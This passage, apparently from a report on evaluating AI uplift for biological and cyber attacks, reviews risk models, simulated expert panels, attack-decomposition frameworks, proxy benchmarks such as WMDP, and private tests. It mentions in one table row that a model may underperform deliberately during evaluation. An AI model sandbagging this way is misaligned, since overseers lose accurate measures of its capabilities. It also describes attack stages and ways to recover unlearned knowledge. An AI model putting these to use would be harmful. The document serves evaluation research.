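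Righetti then supposes that evaluations have found two things. In a controlled trial, AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make an influenza virus, and an expert panel judges attack plans produced with AI to be satisfactory. The first result changes $L$ as follows:

| Group | People ($A$) | Could make the virus, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
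| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Bachelor's degrees in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% | 11% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

The middle group matters most because it is large and its capability increases greatly. Before accounting for $O$, the number of capable people in it rises from 200,000 to 2.2 million. Righetti also assumes that an easier attack would tempt more people, so doubles $R$ for this group from 0.03 to 0.06 per million.

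With these changes, the chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These estimates have very wide ranges. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance is 0.02% to 1.4% before the changes and 0.15% to 13% after them.

The calculation is useful partly because it shows where the evidence is thin. Public data give a fair idea of how many people hold biology degrees and how deadly epidemics can be, but very little information about $R$. Experts disagree about $R$, and security agencies may have private data on it. An evaluation can measure something close to $L$, but not $R$. This gap matters because the factors multiply. If only $L$ for the middle group rises to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If only $R$ rises to one person per million, they stay below 33,000. If both rise, they exceed 100,000.

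Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's. Some individual ranges did not overlap. The similar medians also support Righetti's estimates less than they appear to, because the reviewers had read a draft that included those estimates. Righetti had also drawn on the survey by Williams and colleagues, and the five superforecasters came from that survey.

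### Panels of language models

If nine experts need weeks for one scenario, nobody can redo the estimates each time a new model comes out. Lorenz and Fritz therefore replace the panel with language models. Five copies of a model each receive a different professional persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. They give estimates with reasons, another copy writes an anonymous summary, and the panel then revises its estimates.

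Estimates are hard to check when nobody knows the right answers, so Lorenz and Fritz look for tests that any reliable estimator should pass. In the first test, they hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had a panel predict it from the other agents' scores. For the two leading commercial models they tried, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents' scores.

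They then withheld evidence to see whether the predictions changed. Without the names of the agents and the benchmark, the predictions were little better than noise. Restoring the agents' names accounted for most of the improvement. This shows that the panels use what they know, but here that is mainly which AI systems are strong. The risk models require someone who knows how criminals work, and an accurate guess at a benchmark score is poor evidence of that knowledge.

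The third check compared the simulated panels with people. On the questions from the malware pilot, panels running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed by 16.6. The imitation is impressive, but it is no evidence that Group A was right. Panels running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either group. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about half the human median, and for 2300 the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. In general, simulated and human panels agreed near a known baseline and disagreed where the humans were least certain, which is where evaluators most need help.

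Simulated experts also agree with one another too much. After one round of feedback, estimates from different personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 points on average, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore more like one expert asked five times than a panel of five. In the benchmark test, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

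These weaknesses matter for the nine cyber scenarios because simulated experts supplied the estimates for eight of them. In the one scenario that people also estimated, the simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some simulated quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. Two other scenarios showed AI reducing the risk. Murray and colleagues say this is partly because the simulated experts reasoned that clumsy AI tools would hinder an attacker, and partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

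Simulated panels are cheap enough for researchers to rerun, which is a clear advantage. In a ransomware study, the panels gave oddly low figures for ransom payments. Their written reasoning showed that most had started from the average over all attacks, including those in which nobody paid. Most of the gap closed once Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question. The malware pilot would have benefited from a similar trial run, because its seven participants were given an ambiguous question. Lorenz and Fritz accept that none of their tests can conclusively prove the estimates accurate.

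### How far to trust the numbers

Human panels' forecasts of rare attacks are also hard to check. Suppose ten years pass without a human-caused epidemic of the size that Williams and colleagues asked about. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten such years is 97%. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore barely help to distinguish the two estimates, although one is five times the other.

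Researchers can score people's forecasts of nearer events, as Parry and colleagues did, and give more weight to those who do well. This is of limited help with the outbreak risk itself. The most accurate fifth of their forecasters had put that risk at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample, and nobody knows which estimate was better.

Averaging experts' estimates removes errors that point in different directions, but not errors that everyone shares. In the laboratory survey, every group's median was too high, so no weighted average of the medians would have been right. Experts may also all overlook kinds of attack that have never happened. The cyber scenarios lean towards attacks that are already common, and Murray and colleagues say that wholly new attacks would need a different method.

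Secrecy is another difficulty. Participants in the malware pilot included staff of British and American government agencies. An official who has seen classified intelligence may be the best-informed person on a panel, but cannot lawfully explain an estimate that rests on it. The discussion step works by letting participants examine one another's evidence. They can't examine the official's, so they must either defer to the official or ignore what may be the best estimate available. The official may also give a vaguer number in case a precise one reveals classified information. Public data are biased too, because attackers rarely publicize their failures and companies often don't disclose breaches.

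Defenders of the method reply that companies and governments have to decide anyway. A company that releases a model has in effect judged the added risk acceptable, whether or not anyone wrote down a figure. Murray and colleagues point out that it is hard to disprove a claim that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. If a risk model instead predicts ten times the damage and the yearly totals do not change, someone has to find the mistake. Righetti likewise argues that a simple model with visible assumptions lets critics change the ones they reject and see how the result changes.

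This is a good argument for publishing the ranges and the reasons behind them, but a weaker one for relying on the midpoint, especially in biology, where there are no yearly totals to check it against. Evaluators can probably learn more from the disagreements. Groups A and B differed because they disagreed about whether solving exercises helps with real malware work, which researchers could study directly. Experiments could also partly settle the dispute over $L$. For $R$, evaluators would need intelligence about people's intentions, and governments hold much of it.

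## Dividing an attack into tasks and questions

The weapons veterans Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed became less sure that terrorists could make a bioweapon once they went through the work stage by stage. Evaluators use a similar method, called decomposition, in which they divide a route to harm into stages, tasks and questions and test a model on each separately. A designer who does not know how a real group would proceed can at least list what it would probably have to do.

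The fullest public example is the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework, which the firms Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group described in three papers in December 2025. Its lead author, Gary Ackerman, also co-wrote the paper that introduced START's database of CBRN events. So far the framework covers only bacteria.

### Objections to long lists of questions

Earlier biological tests, such as the multiple-choice Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, were mostly long lists of unconnected questions. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) make three objections to these tests in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*.

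- Unconnected questions hide how the answers fit together. A model might fail 75% of a set, but the 25% it gets right might amount to fairly full instructions for one important task. A single underlying ability may also decide the answers to 10 or 20 questions, so that one improvement in the model looks like many.
- The lists ignore differences between attackers. A state that wants to modify an organism needs answers to advanced questions, while a small extremist cell needs answers to basic ones. Ackerman and colleagues consider low-skilled attackers especially important because they are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help.
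- Much of the work is not biology. Attackers also have to choose a target and avoid the police, and a model might make them more willing to try in the first place by raising their confidence.

To illustrate the first objection, Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that answer the same 100 questions. One gets 40 right and the other 50, so the second looks more dangerous. They then sort the questions into ten groups of ten, each measuring a different aspect of the risk. The first model got four right in every group, while the second got all ten right in five groups and none in the other five. Which model is the greater risk depends on what the five groups the second model got right measure, and the totals don't show this.

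The same reasoning applies if each group stands for a task in an attack. The second model would then be enough for a skilled team stuck on one of the five tasks the model covers, but not for a novice who needs help with all ten.

### From nine categories to a thousand prompts

The team drafted an outline of a biological attack from the literature and its own earlier work, and asked ten biosecurity experts to correct it. The experts' current and former employers included the FBI's weapons of mass destruction directorate, the White House science office, the US National Intelligence Council and several universities. Officials like these can say that a task is essential without revealing secret evidence for it.

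The final outline has 9 categories, divided into 27 elements. The categories run from deciding to use a biological weapon, through acquiring, producing and delivering the agent, to avoiding discovery, which matters at every stage. The team then asked the same ten experts to list the tasks an attacker would have to carry out, including only those that are specific to biological attacks and unlikely to change for at least five years. It merged their lists into 117 tasks. The experts marked each task as essential or only helpful, noted whether it applied to every attack or just some, and guessed how much a language model could help with it.

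Next, seven experts and eight non-experts wrote questions that an attacker might ask while working on each task. The non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability, with little or no technical background in biology. The team included them because an untrained attacker would ask different questions than a microbiologist would, and it could not recruit real attackers. At least three people worked on every task, and five worked on the tasks where the experts had expected AI to help most. Together they wrote 2,991 questions, which the team cut to 1,361 by merging duplicates and removing questions that were unclear, that anyone could easily answer without AI, or that concerned terrorism in general.

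Evaluators still have to turn each question into a prompt, the exact wording they give a model. For *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) collected over 7,000 candidate prompts through a web-based writing exercise, red teaming and a search of existing question sets. They then removed duplicates and weak items, and kept only the 1,010 prompts whose answers would indicate uplift. A prompt qualified if ordinary web search gave a wrong answer, if finding the answer would take a long time or require further analysis, or if the answer did not seem to be online.

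This filter builds the internet baseline into the questions. If a model answers one well, it has provided information that a search would not easily have found, and the evaluator does not need a control group to show this. But the baseline will go out of date as more information appears online and search tools improve.

The team published the outline but shares the ordered list of 117 tasks only with vetted users, because a malicious reader could use it as step-by-step instructions. The outline also omits the details of the last four categories.

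### What the first trial found

In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) report a pilot on an openly available model. They do not name the model because it refused only 8.1% of the prompts, and naming it might help an attacker. However, the team had tried to keep refusals low so they would have more answers to rate.

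Unlike many test designers, the team used the names of real biological weapons agents instead of harmless substitutes. There may be less public information about laboratory work with a dangerous pathogen than with a common laboratory species, but more about the pathogen's history as a weapon. A model trained on this information could perform better or worse with the dangerous organism than with its substitute, which is a problem for any proxy that replaces one organism with another.

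Fifteen experts rated 942 answers, which averaged 7.32 out of 10 for accuracy but only 4.75 for completeness. A completeness score of 4 means that an answer contains some of the relevant steps but is unlikely to be enough to carry out the task. The experts also rated how hazardous each answer would be if it were public. About 10% of the answers scored at least 6 on all three measures, and 1% scored at least 8. The team converted such figures to letter grades, with an A meaning little risk, and gave the model a B+ at the lower threshold and an A− at the higher one.

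The scores were similar across the nine categories, so the pilot did little to show where the risk lies, which is one of the main reasons for having categories. Ackerman and colleagues conclude that the developer should strengthen the model's safeguards generally. Some categories were also too small to compare. Judging by the percentages, the smallest had only 18 answers, so one answer changes its score by more than five percentage points.

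The category results for answers that were either hazardous or both accurate and complete cannot be right. They range from 76% to 94%, but across all the model's answers, only 17.8% passed the lower threshold for hazard and 42.3% passed it for completeness, so the combined figure cannot exceed about 60%. The paper's overall figure of 47.6%, on which the B+ grade is based, is possible. The failing grades that the paper gives every category on this measure are presumably a mistake.

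The pilot also only partly answers the team's own first objection. The dangerous 10% of answers might be scattered across many tasks, or they might together complete a single task. The published results are broken down by category, which is too coarse to show which is true. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a later framework for testing AI systems that do biological research, calls the project an important step but "primarily task-centric", and notes that the project has no explicit scale for how far misuse has escalated.

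Because the prompts have no answer key, nobody can leak the answers or train a model on them. But experts have to read every answer, and each of the fifteen rated about 200 to 400. Ackerman and colleagues say the method is slower than multiple choice but takes far fewer resources than red teaming.

### Tasks that follow a chain

A model that can describe a task may not be able to do it. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), researchers from SecureBio and Active Site give AI agents software tools and ask them to produce working results, which a computer then checks. One of their seven principles for such tests is that tasks should match individual steps on a route to harm, so that the results together help evaluators estimate whether a model could complete the whole route.

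The benchmark has three tasks related to obtaining a DNA sequence. The agent designs pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join together, works on a problem related to the checks that DNA suppliers make on their orders, and writes a program for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. For comparison, biologists with doctorates or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of programming experience, spent a total of 175 hours on the same tasks without AI, with at most five hours for each task. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

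| Task | Human experts, average | Eight AI models, lowest to highest | Models that refused at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 3 |
| Supplier checks | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 (four models only) | 4 |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. This overstates the results for the task on supplier checks, where only four of the eight models have usable scores. Three models refused that task every time, and a fourth refused it 90% of the time.

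The human scores are also hard to interpret. The biologists had to write code for jobs they would normally do by hand or with dedicated software, and some lost marks through programming errors. They worked from an earlier version of the instructions, which contained more hints, and the researchers later changed the details of the robot task. Liu and colleagues accept that the format may have understated what experts can do. The results are strong evidence that models can do these tasks, but weaker evidence of how far they outperform a specialist using familiar tools.

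The team also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using standard harmless materials. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the programs, and a person ran them and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts joined the DNA correctly, a better record than the model had in simulation, although critics of computer-based tests usually expect performance to drop in the real world. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its work in simulation, whereas in the laboratory it kept revising until the program ran.

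As Liu and colleagues state, the three tasks do not test every step of the chain. An agent can do most of the work in all three by writing code, so high scores are little evidence about steps that require manual skill, physical premises or the cooperation of other people.

### Stages of a cyberattack

Cyber evaluators could use lists of attack stages that defenders had already drawn up. The defence company Lockheed Martin publishes a scheme that divides an attack into seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious software), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and carrying out the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, lists techniques that real attackers have used and groups them by purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that AI companies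 base their threat models on schemes like these.

Such schemes do not show which stages are hardest for attackers. To find out, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied records of real incidents for *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Their sources were Google threat analysts' records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, a public database of significant cyber incidents, and detailed breach reports from Mandiant, a security company Google owns. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on previously unknown software flaws, based on how common each type is, how much damage it does and how much AI might help.

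The researchers then used public accounts to pick thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, such as the WannaCry ransomware and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid. Ten security experts at Google estimated how many working days and how much money each stage would take if a moderately skilled colleague had to repeat the attack without AI. The researchers called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. Weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of the total on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19% on average.

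With so few cases, one attack can change the result a lot. The final stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. The costs also depend on the attacker the experts imagined, a mid-level security expert at Google. Such a person is probably more skilled than most criminals, who might find other stages harder.

To test for these bottlenecks, the team selected 50 private challenges from the security firm Pattern Labs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental Google model, solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded on 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection and attribution, but on only 6% of those about exploiting software flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that existing tests concentrated on exploitation and neglected reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access to a system. Even an imperfect list of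 attack stages helps designers see which stages have no tests.

Outsiders could repeat only part of this work. Anyone can look up the famous attacks, but Google's records of how people misuse AI, and much of Mandiant's data, are private. Like the record of terrorist plots, these records cover only attempts that somebody noticed.

### What decomposition assumes

A test of this kind covers only the tasks on its list, and nobody can prove that the list is complete. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody who worked on theirs has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so they had to rely on "proxy knowledge of past cases and deductive reasoning". A more motivated attacker might find a route they missed. Ackerman and colleagues reply that their experts, who had assessed such threats for governments or studied them academically, probably know more about biological weapons than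 most attackers do. That is plausible, but a failed programme such as Aum's is much more informative about the early steps than about the later ones.

Some of the gaps are deliberate. The framework does not cover viruses, or language models used with automated laboratories or specialised protein-design AI. The team also set aside questions about terrorism in general, for possible use in other tests. This is somewhat inconsistent with its third objection, because an attacker with a biological weapon still has to solve the ordinary problems of any terrorist plot. An evaluator who used only this set of questions would miss those problems.

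*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) divides the work differently, with questions that span five stages of creating a biological threat instead of nine categories. Either division may be reasonable, but agreement among the experts on one project is weak evidence that they have thought of everything. Ackerman and colleagues argue that outsiders can criticise their structure because it is explicit. However, only vetted users can see the list of tasks, where a missing step would be easiest to spot.

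Even with a complete list, evaluators would still have to combine the results for separate steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and that tests of each step on its own suggest a 90% chance of success with a model's help. If failures at different steps are unrelated, the chance of completing the attack is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%.$$

If the same weakness causes every failure, anyone who gets through the first step will get through the rest, and the chance of completing every step is 90%. If small errors in early steps build up and ruin later steps, the chance could be well below 35%. Testing the steps separately cannot show which case applies.

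In cybersecurity, evaluators can compare results on parts of an attack with results on the whole attack, and have found large differences. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records that the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's skills test, but did not complete any of the 13 challenges in a newer version from start to finish. Google concluded that the model had reached a level that calls for extra caution, but not the capability threshold itself. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found that access to 2025 models mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack.

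Later models have narrowed the gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models separate hacking tasks and also places them in simulated company networks to carry out long attacks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest separate tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. It completed a 32-step attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts, and an attack on a second network, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the model already had access when it started, so even these tests left out part of a real attack. An evaluator who looked only at the separate tasks would have overestimated the model's reliability, but assuming that models always fail at long attacks would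 also have been wrong within months.

The steps of a biological attack also depend on one another. The choice of agent can affect the choice of target, and different ways of producing the agent call for different precautions against discovery. A model could therefore answer every question well without its answers fitting together into a workable plan.

Ackerman's experts thought that a biological plot often returns to earlier steps and that attackers can choose among several routes. The team therefore called its outline a "schema" instead of a chain, which would imply that an attacker follows a single route, step by step.

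Alternative routes change the arithmetic. If an attacker has three ways to complete a step, each with an independent 30% chance of success, and can try them all, the chance that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%.$$

An evaluator who tested only one of the three, or averaged all three scores, would report 30%. A stage is therefore a reliable bottleneck only if every route passes through it. The pilot's overall grades do not reflect which tasks apply only to certain routes, but the team's experts recorded this, so a user with the full list could take it into account.

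Loops matter because an attacker who fails can go back and try something else, as the staff at Stepnogorsk did for years. Asking a model each question once does not measure whether it can help someone recover from a failure, although a patient group may need the most help with this. Attackers can also change their route in response to AI. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as models make some stages cheaper, and plan to keep revising their list of attacks.

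## Question sets that stand in for secret knowledge

To test a model directly on how to make a weapon, an evaluator needs a list of correct answers. That list would be an information hazard, and for nuclear weapon design it would also be classified. Designers therefore ask about material that is close to the dangerous knowledge but safe enough to write down. Such a question set is called a proxy benchmark. Evaluators who use one assume that a model that can answer questions about the safer material can usually answer questions about the dangerous material too.

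### Questions next to the hazard

The standard example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, one of the long question lists that Ackerman and colleagues criticised. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,520 on biology, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. Companies kept their own tests private at the time, and the team wanted a measure of hazardous knowledge that any researcher could use. It also wanted a way to test "unlearning", altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest.

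Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general facts, such as what ransomware is; specialist knowledge, such as expert virology; and directly dangerous knowledge, such as instructions for a weapon. All the questions come from the middle level, and each relates to the dangerous level in one of three ways:

- Some cover a precursor, which a person would need to know first. Published research on making pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses.
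- Some cover a neighbour. A topic such as chemical synthesis ranges from harmless to very dangerous, so the writers chose questions near the boundary.
- Some cover a component. A cyberweapon has several parts, and the writers asked about parts whose uses are mainly offensive.

The questions are based on threat models for each field, but they do not cover every stage equally. In cybersecurity, 1,455 of the 2,225 questions concern weaponization and finding flaws in software, because the team considered weaponization the hardest part of most attacks and thought AI could help a great deal there. Only 21 concern reconnaissance, which Rodriguez and colleagues later found to be a common bottleneck. A model's overall cyber score therefore barely reflects its ability at reconnaissance.

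At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. Specialists flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team removed it immediately. Two more experts then judged each biology and chemistry question, and the team had the whole set assessed against US export-control law. A specialist could have a question removed without explaining what made it dangerous, so the team could use sensitive knowledge without publishing it. The team also left out some areas of biology, and included nothing on how to release a pandemic pathogen beyond what its questions on historical attacks covered.

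This filter removes the questions closest to the danger, so Li and colleagues checked whether the remaining ones could still measure hazardous knowledge. They tested two open models, before and after unlearning, on the public questions and on 122 biology questions they had removed as sensitive and kept private. Each model scored about the same on both sets, and unlearning lowered both scores. The researchers concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge.

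This evidence is fairly weak. It covers only two models, and both question sets came from the same project in the same format, so they may share flaws. The unlearning was also crude. One model's score on the virology questions in a general academic test fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A method that erases most of a model's knowledge of virology would lower its scores on both question sets even if the two kinds of knowledge were only loosely connected.

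### What has to be true for a proxy to work

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind proxy tests step by step. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable, and industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use them. The paper's template is an inability argument, meaning that a model is judged safe because it could not do the harmful thing even without safeguards.

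The example threat actor is a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that a model would raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more capable kind of attacker. The proxy is two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding flaws and the other on exploiting them. A company has to defend five premises to conclude that this threat model is of no concern.

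| Premise | Evidence that would support it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen threat models include the easiest ways to cause serious harm | Published threat research and outside review | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| A model that could help the attacker would do well on the exercises | Similarity to the steps of a real attack, expert judgement, and successful predictions of results on other tasks | The company may choose exercises that its model fails, or skills may combine in ways that separate scores miss |
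| The pass mark separates useful help from useless help | Scores of real non-experts and apprentices working without the model | Volunteers may lack an attacker's motives and constraints |
| The evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Records of the prompts, tools and extra training they used, checked by outsiders | Attackers may have better data, or the model may underperform deliberately |
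| The model scored below the pass mark | The results and a second analysis of them | Someone may have made a mistake in running or interpreting the test |

Missing threat information weakens the first premise most. Goemans and colleagues suggest that companies work with national cybersecurity authorities, who may know about unpublished attacks. For wholly new kinds of attack, they rely on monitoring after release, since nobody can write an exercise for an unforeseen attack.

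The second premise makes a test a proxy. Goemans and colleagues set a demanding standard for it, which is that a low score on either set of exercises should be enough to dismiss the threat model. That makes sense if the attacker has to do both jobs and can get help with them only from the model. But Li and colleagues point out that once a skilled person packages an attack into a common hacking tool, people with much less skill can use it. An attacker who can get such a tool may not need the model's help with exploitation, so a low score on those exercises would be less reassuring than it looks.

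### Why a low score tells evaluators more than a high one

If every model that could help the attacker would pass the test, then a model that fails cannot help. But a model that passes might still be harmless, just as a person who passes a written driving test may be unable to drive. Li and colleagues similarly say that a model with a high WMDP score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon.

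Goemans and colleagues treat each premise as simply true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. An invented example shows how this would work. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous in some particular way, and give it an easy test that 95% of dangerous models and 80% of harmless ones would pass. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous is

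$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 6\%.$$

If it passes, the chance is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.8} \approx 23\%.$$

Failing cuts the estimate by more than two thirds, while passing hardly changes it. On a harder test, fewer harmless models would pass, so a pass would be stronger evidence of danger. But some dangerous models would fail as well, so a failure would be less reassuring.

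Even on an easy test, a low score is reassuring only about the model as tested. Refusals can lower a score, though often only slightly. Meta found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 3–4% of the questions in its private biology tests. Tools can matter much more. Models scored dramatically higher on questions that normally require reading a particular scientific paper when they were given a tool for searching the papers, so someone who connects a model to a good search tool isn't limited to what it learned in training. Further training, which anyone can do with an open-weight model, can also restore lost knowledge. When Li and colleagues trained a model that had undergone unlearning on more text about computing, its score on the cyber questions recovered.

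A high score is still a reason to test a model further. Li and colleagues suggest that a model scoring above some level on WMDP should get more thorough tests, such as red teaming by biosecurity experts. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested had reached its warning level for biological and chemical risks. To say more, it would have needed detailed threat modelling and deeper testing, and more questions of the same kind would probably not have been enough.

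### Guessing, memorising and reaching the ceiling

Models can often answer multiple-choice questions without the knowledge that the questions are supposed to test. The researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous text from training data, had three models answer WMDP's biology questions without seeing the questions, only the options. All three chose the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions in the version they used. If each model had guessed independently at random, this would have happened about 20 times. A model that knew no relevant biology, but got these 405 right from such clues and guessed at the rest, would score

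$$0.318 + 0.682 \times 0.25 \approx 49\%.$$

The length of an answer can be one such clue. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 cyber questions in WMDP. An attack on a model that had undergone unlearning raised its score on 21 of them, and the right answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21. The same was true of one of the other seven questions (14%), but with so few questions the comparison is only suggestive.

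Some of this guessing requires knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the missing question is about recycling and answer that. A model that does the latter knows something about the subject, so the 405 questions probably overstate the problem.

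*Deep Ignorance* dropped those questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. Another remedy, from *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), is to combine the options for several related questions into one list and have the model match each question to an answer. The evaluator can also delete a correct answer from the list to test whether the model answers that nothing fits. Asking for written answers removes the options altogether, but having experts mark them is expensive. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore explores automated marking, both of factual answers and of laboratory protocols that models write.

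Guessing raises scores, so it mainly makes high scores less meaningful, and a low score is still nearly as reassuring. It can also make unlearning look less effective than it is, because a model that has lost the knowledge can still answer some questions correctly from the clues.

Models may also have seen published tests in training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of their biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. This matters less if a model has memorised the fact being tested, because an attacker could ask for that fact, but more if it has memorised the answers to the test, since it may know little else about the subject. Evaluators cannot tell from the score which has happened. Li and colleagues suggest writing questions from papers published after a model's training data ends, although the questions would need constant replacement.

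WMDP is also now too easy to distinguish between strong models. GPT-4 scored 81.6% on its biology questions in 2024. Developers still reported WMDP results in 2026, and in Meta's tests that year the best of four open-weight models scored 86.4% on a slightly smaller set of the same questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for RAND in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Many of the tasks they examined no longer provided information about new models. A harder group still did, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks. Averaging over all the tasks would partly hide those gains.

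When models reach the maximum score on an easy test, evaluators have to switch to harder questions, and a low score on those is weaker evidence of safety.

### Tests that developers keep private

The usual protection against memorising is a held-out test, whose questions stay private. One of the best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed to measure how well a model can troubleshoot virology experiments. In 2025, o3 matched a top team of virologists on this test. Meta used only the 101 text-only questions, so its results don't cover the questions that depend on images.

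Meta also commissioned two private tests from Frontier Design Group, one of the firms behind the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework. For the BioKnowledge Proxy, experts listed the laboratory work involved in acquiring, producing and processing dangerous bacteria, viruses and toxins. They replaced each dangerous agent with a less harmful one that has similar properties, and wrote 300 questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. For the BioProtocol Proxy, they chose 15 low-risk organisms and wrote 60 full laboratory protocols, including variants for different methods and conditions. The 400 questions in this second set test whether a model can put steps in order, correct a wrong order, or identify a missing step.

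The results for the same four open-weight models vary greatly from test to test.

| Test | Type of answer | Lowest to highest model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | One correct option | 78.1–86.4% | Not given |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, 200 questions | One correct option | 69.5–76.5% | Not given |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, 100 questions | Several correct options | 28.7–42.2% | Not given |
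| BioProtocol Proxy | One correct option | 43.6–51.0% | Not given |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Several correct options | 23.8–40.7% | 22% |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Several correct options | 31.2–48.1% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Several correct options | 32.7–47.4% | 33% |

The two parts of the BioKnowledge Proxy show how much question format can matter. Their questions differ, so the format may not explain the whole gap between them, but guessing is much harder when several options can be right. If each of five options can be right or wrong, there are 32 possible combinations, so a random guess would be correct about 3% of the time.

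All four models matched or outscored the human experts on the three tests with a human baseline, except for a 0.3-point shortfall on the molecular biology test. The lowest scores all came from Meta's coding model, which Meta had cleared for release by comparing it with other open models. An inability argument that required scores below expert level would have failed for this model, or at best been too close to call.

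Private tests can also let governments use secret knowledge without revealing it. Sehwag (2026), in *Introducing DualChem*, describes a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, built with the US government's testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. CAISSI and other government specialists then advised on the scope and the categories of question. Officials could steer the test towards areas that worried them without telling Scale why. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government chose chemistry because of intelligence about a threat or because it was a convenient place to start.

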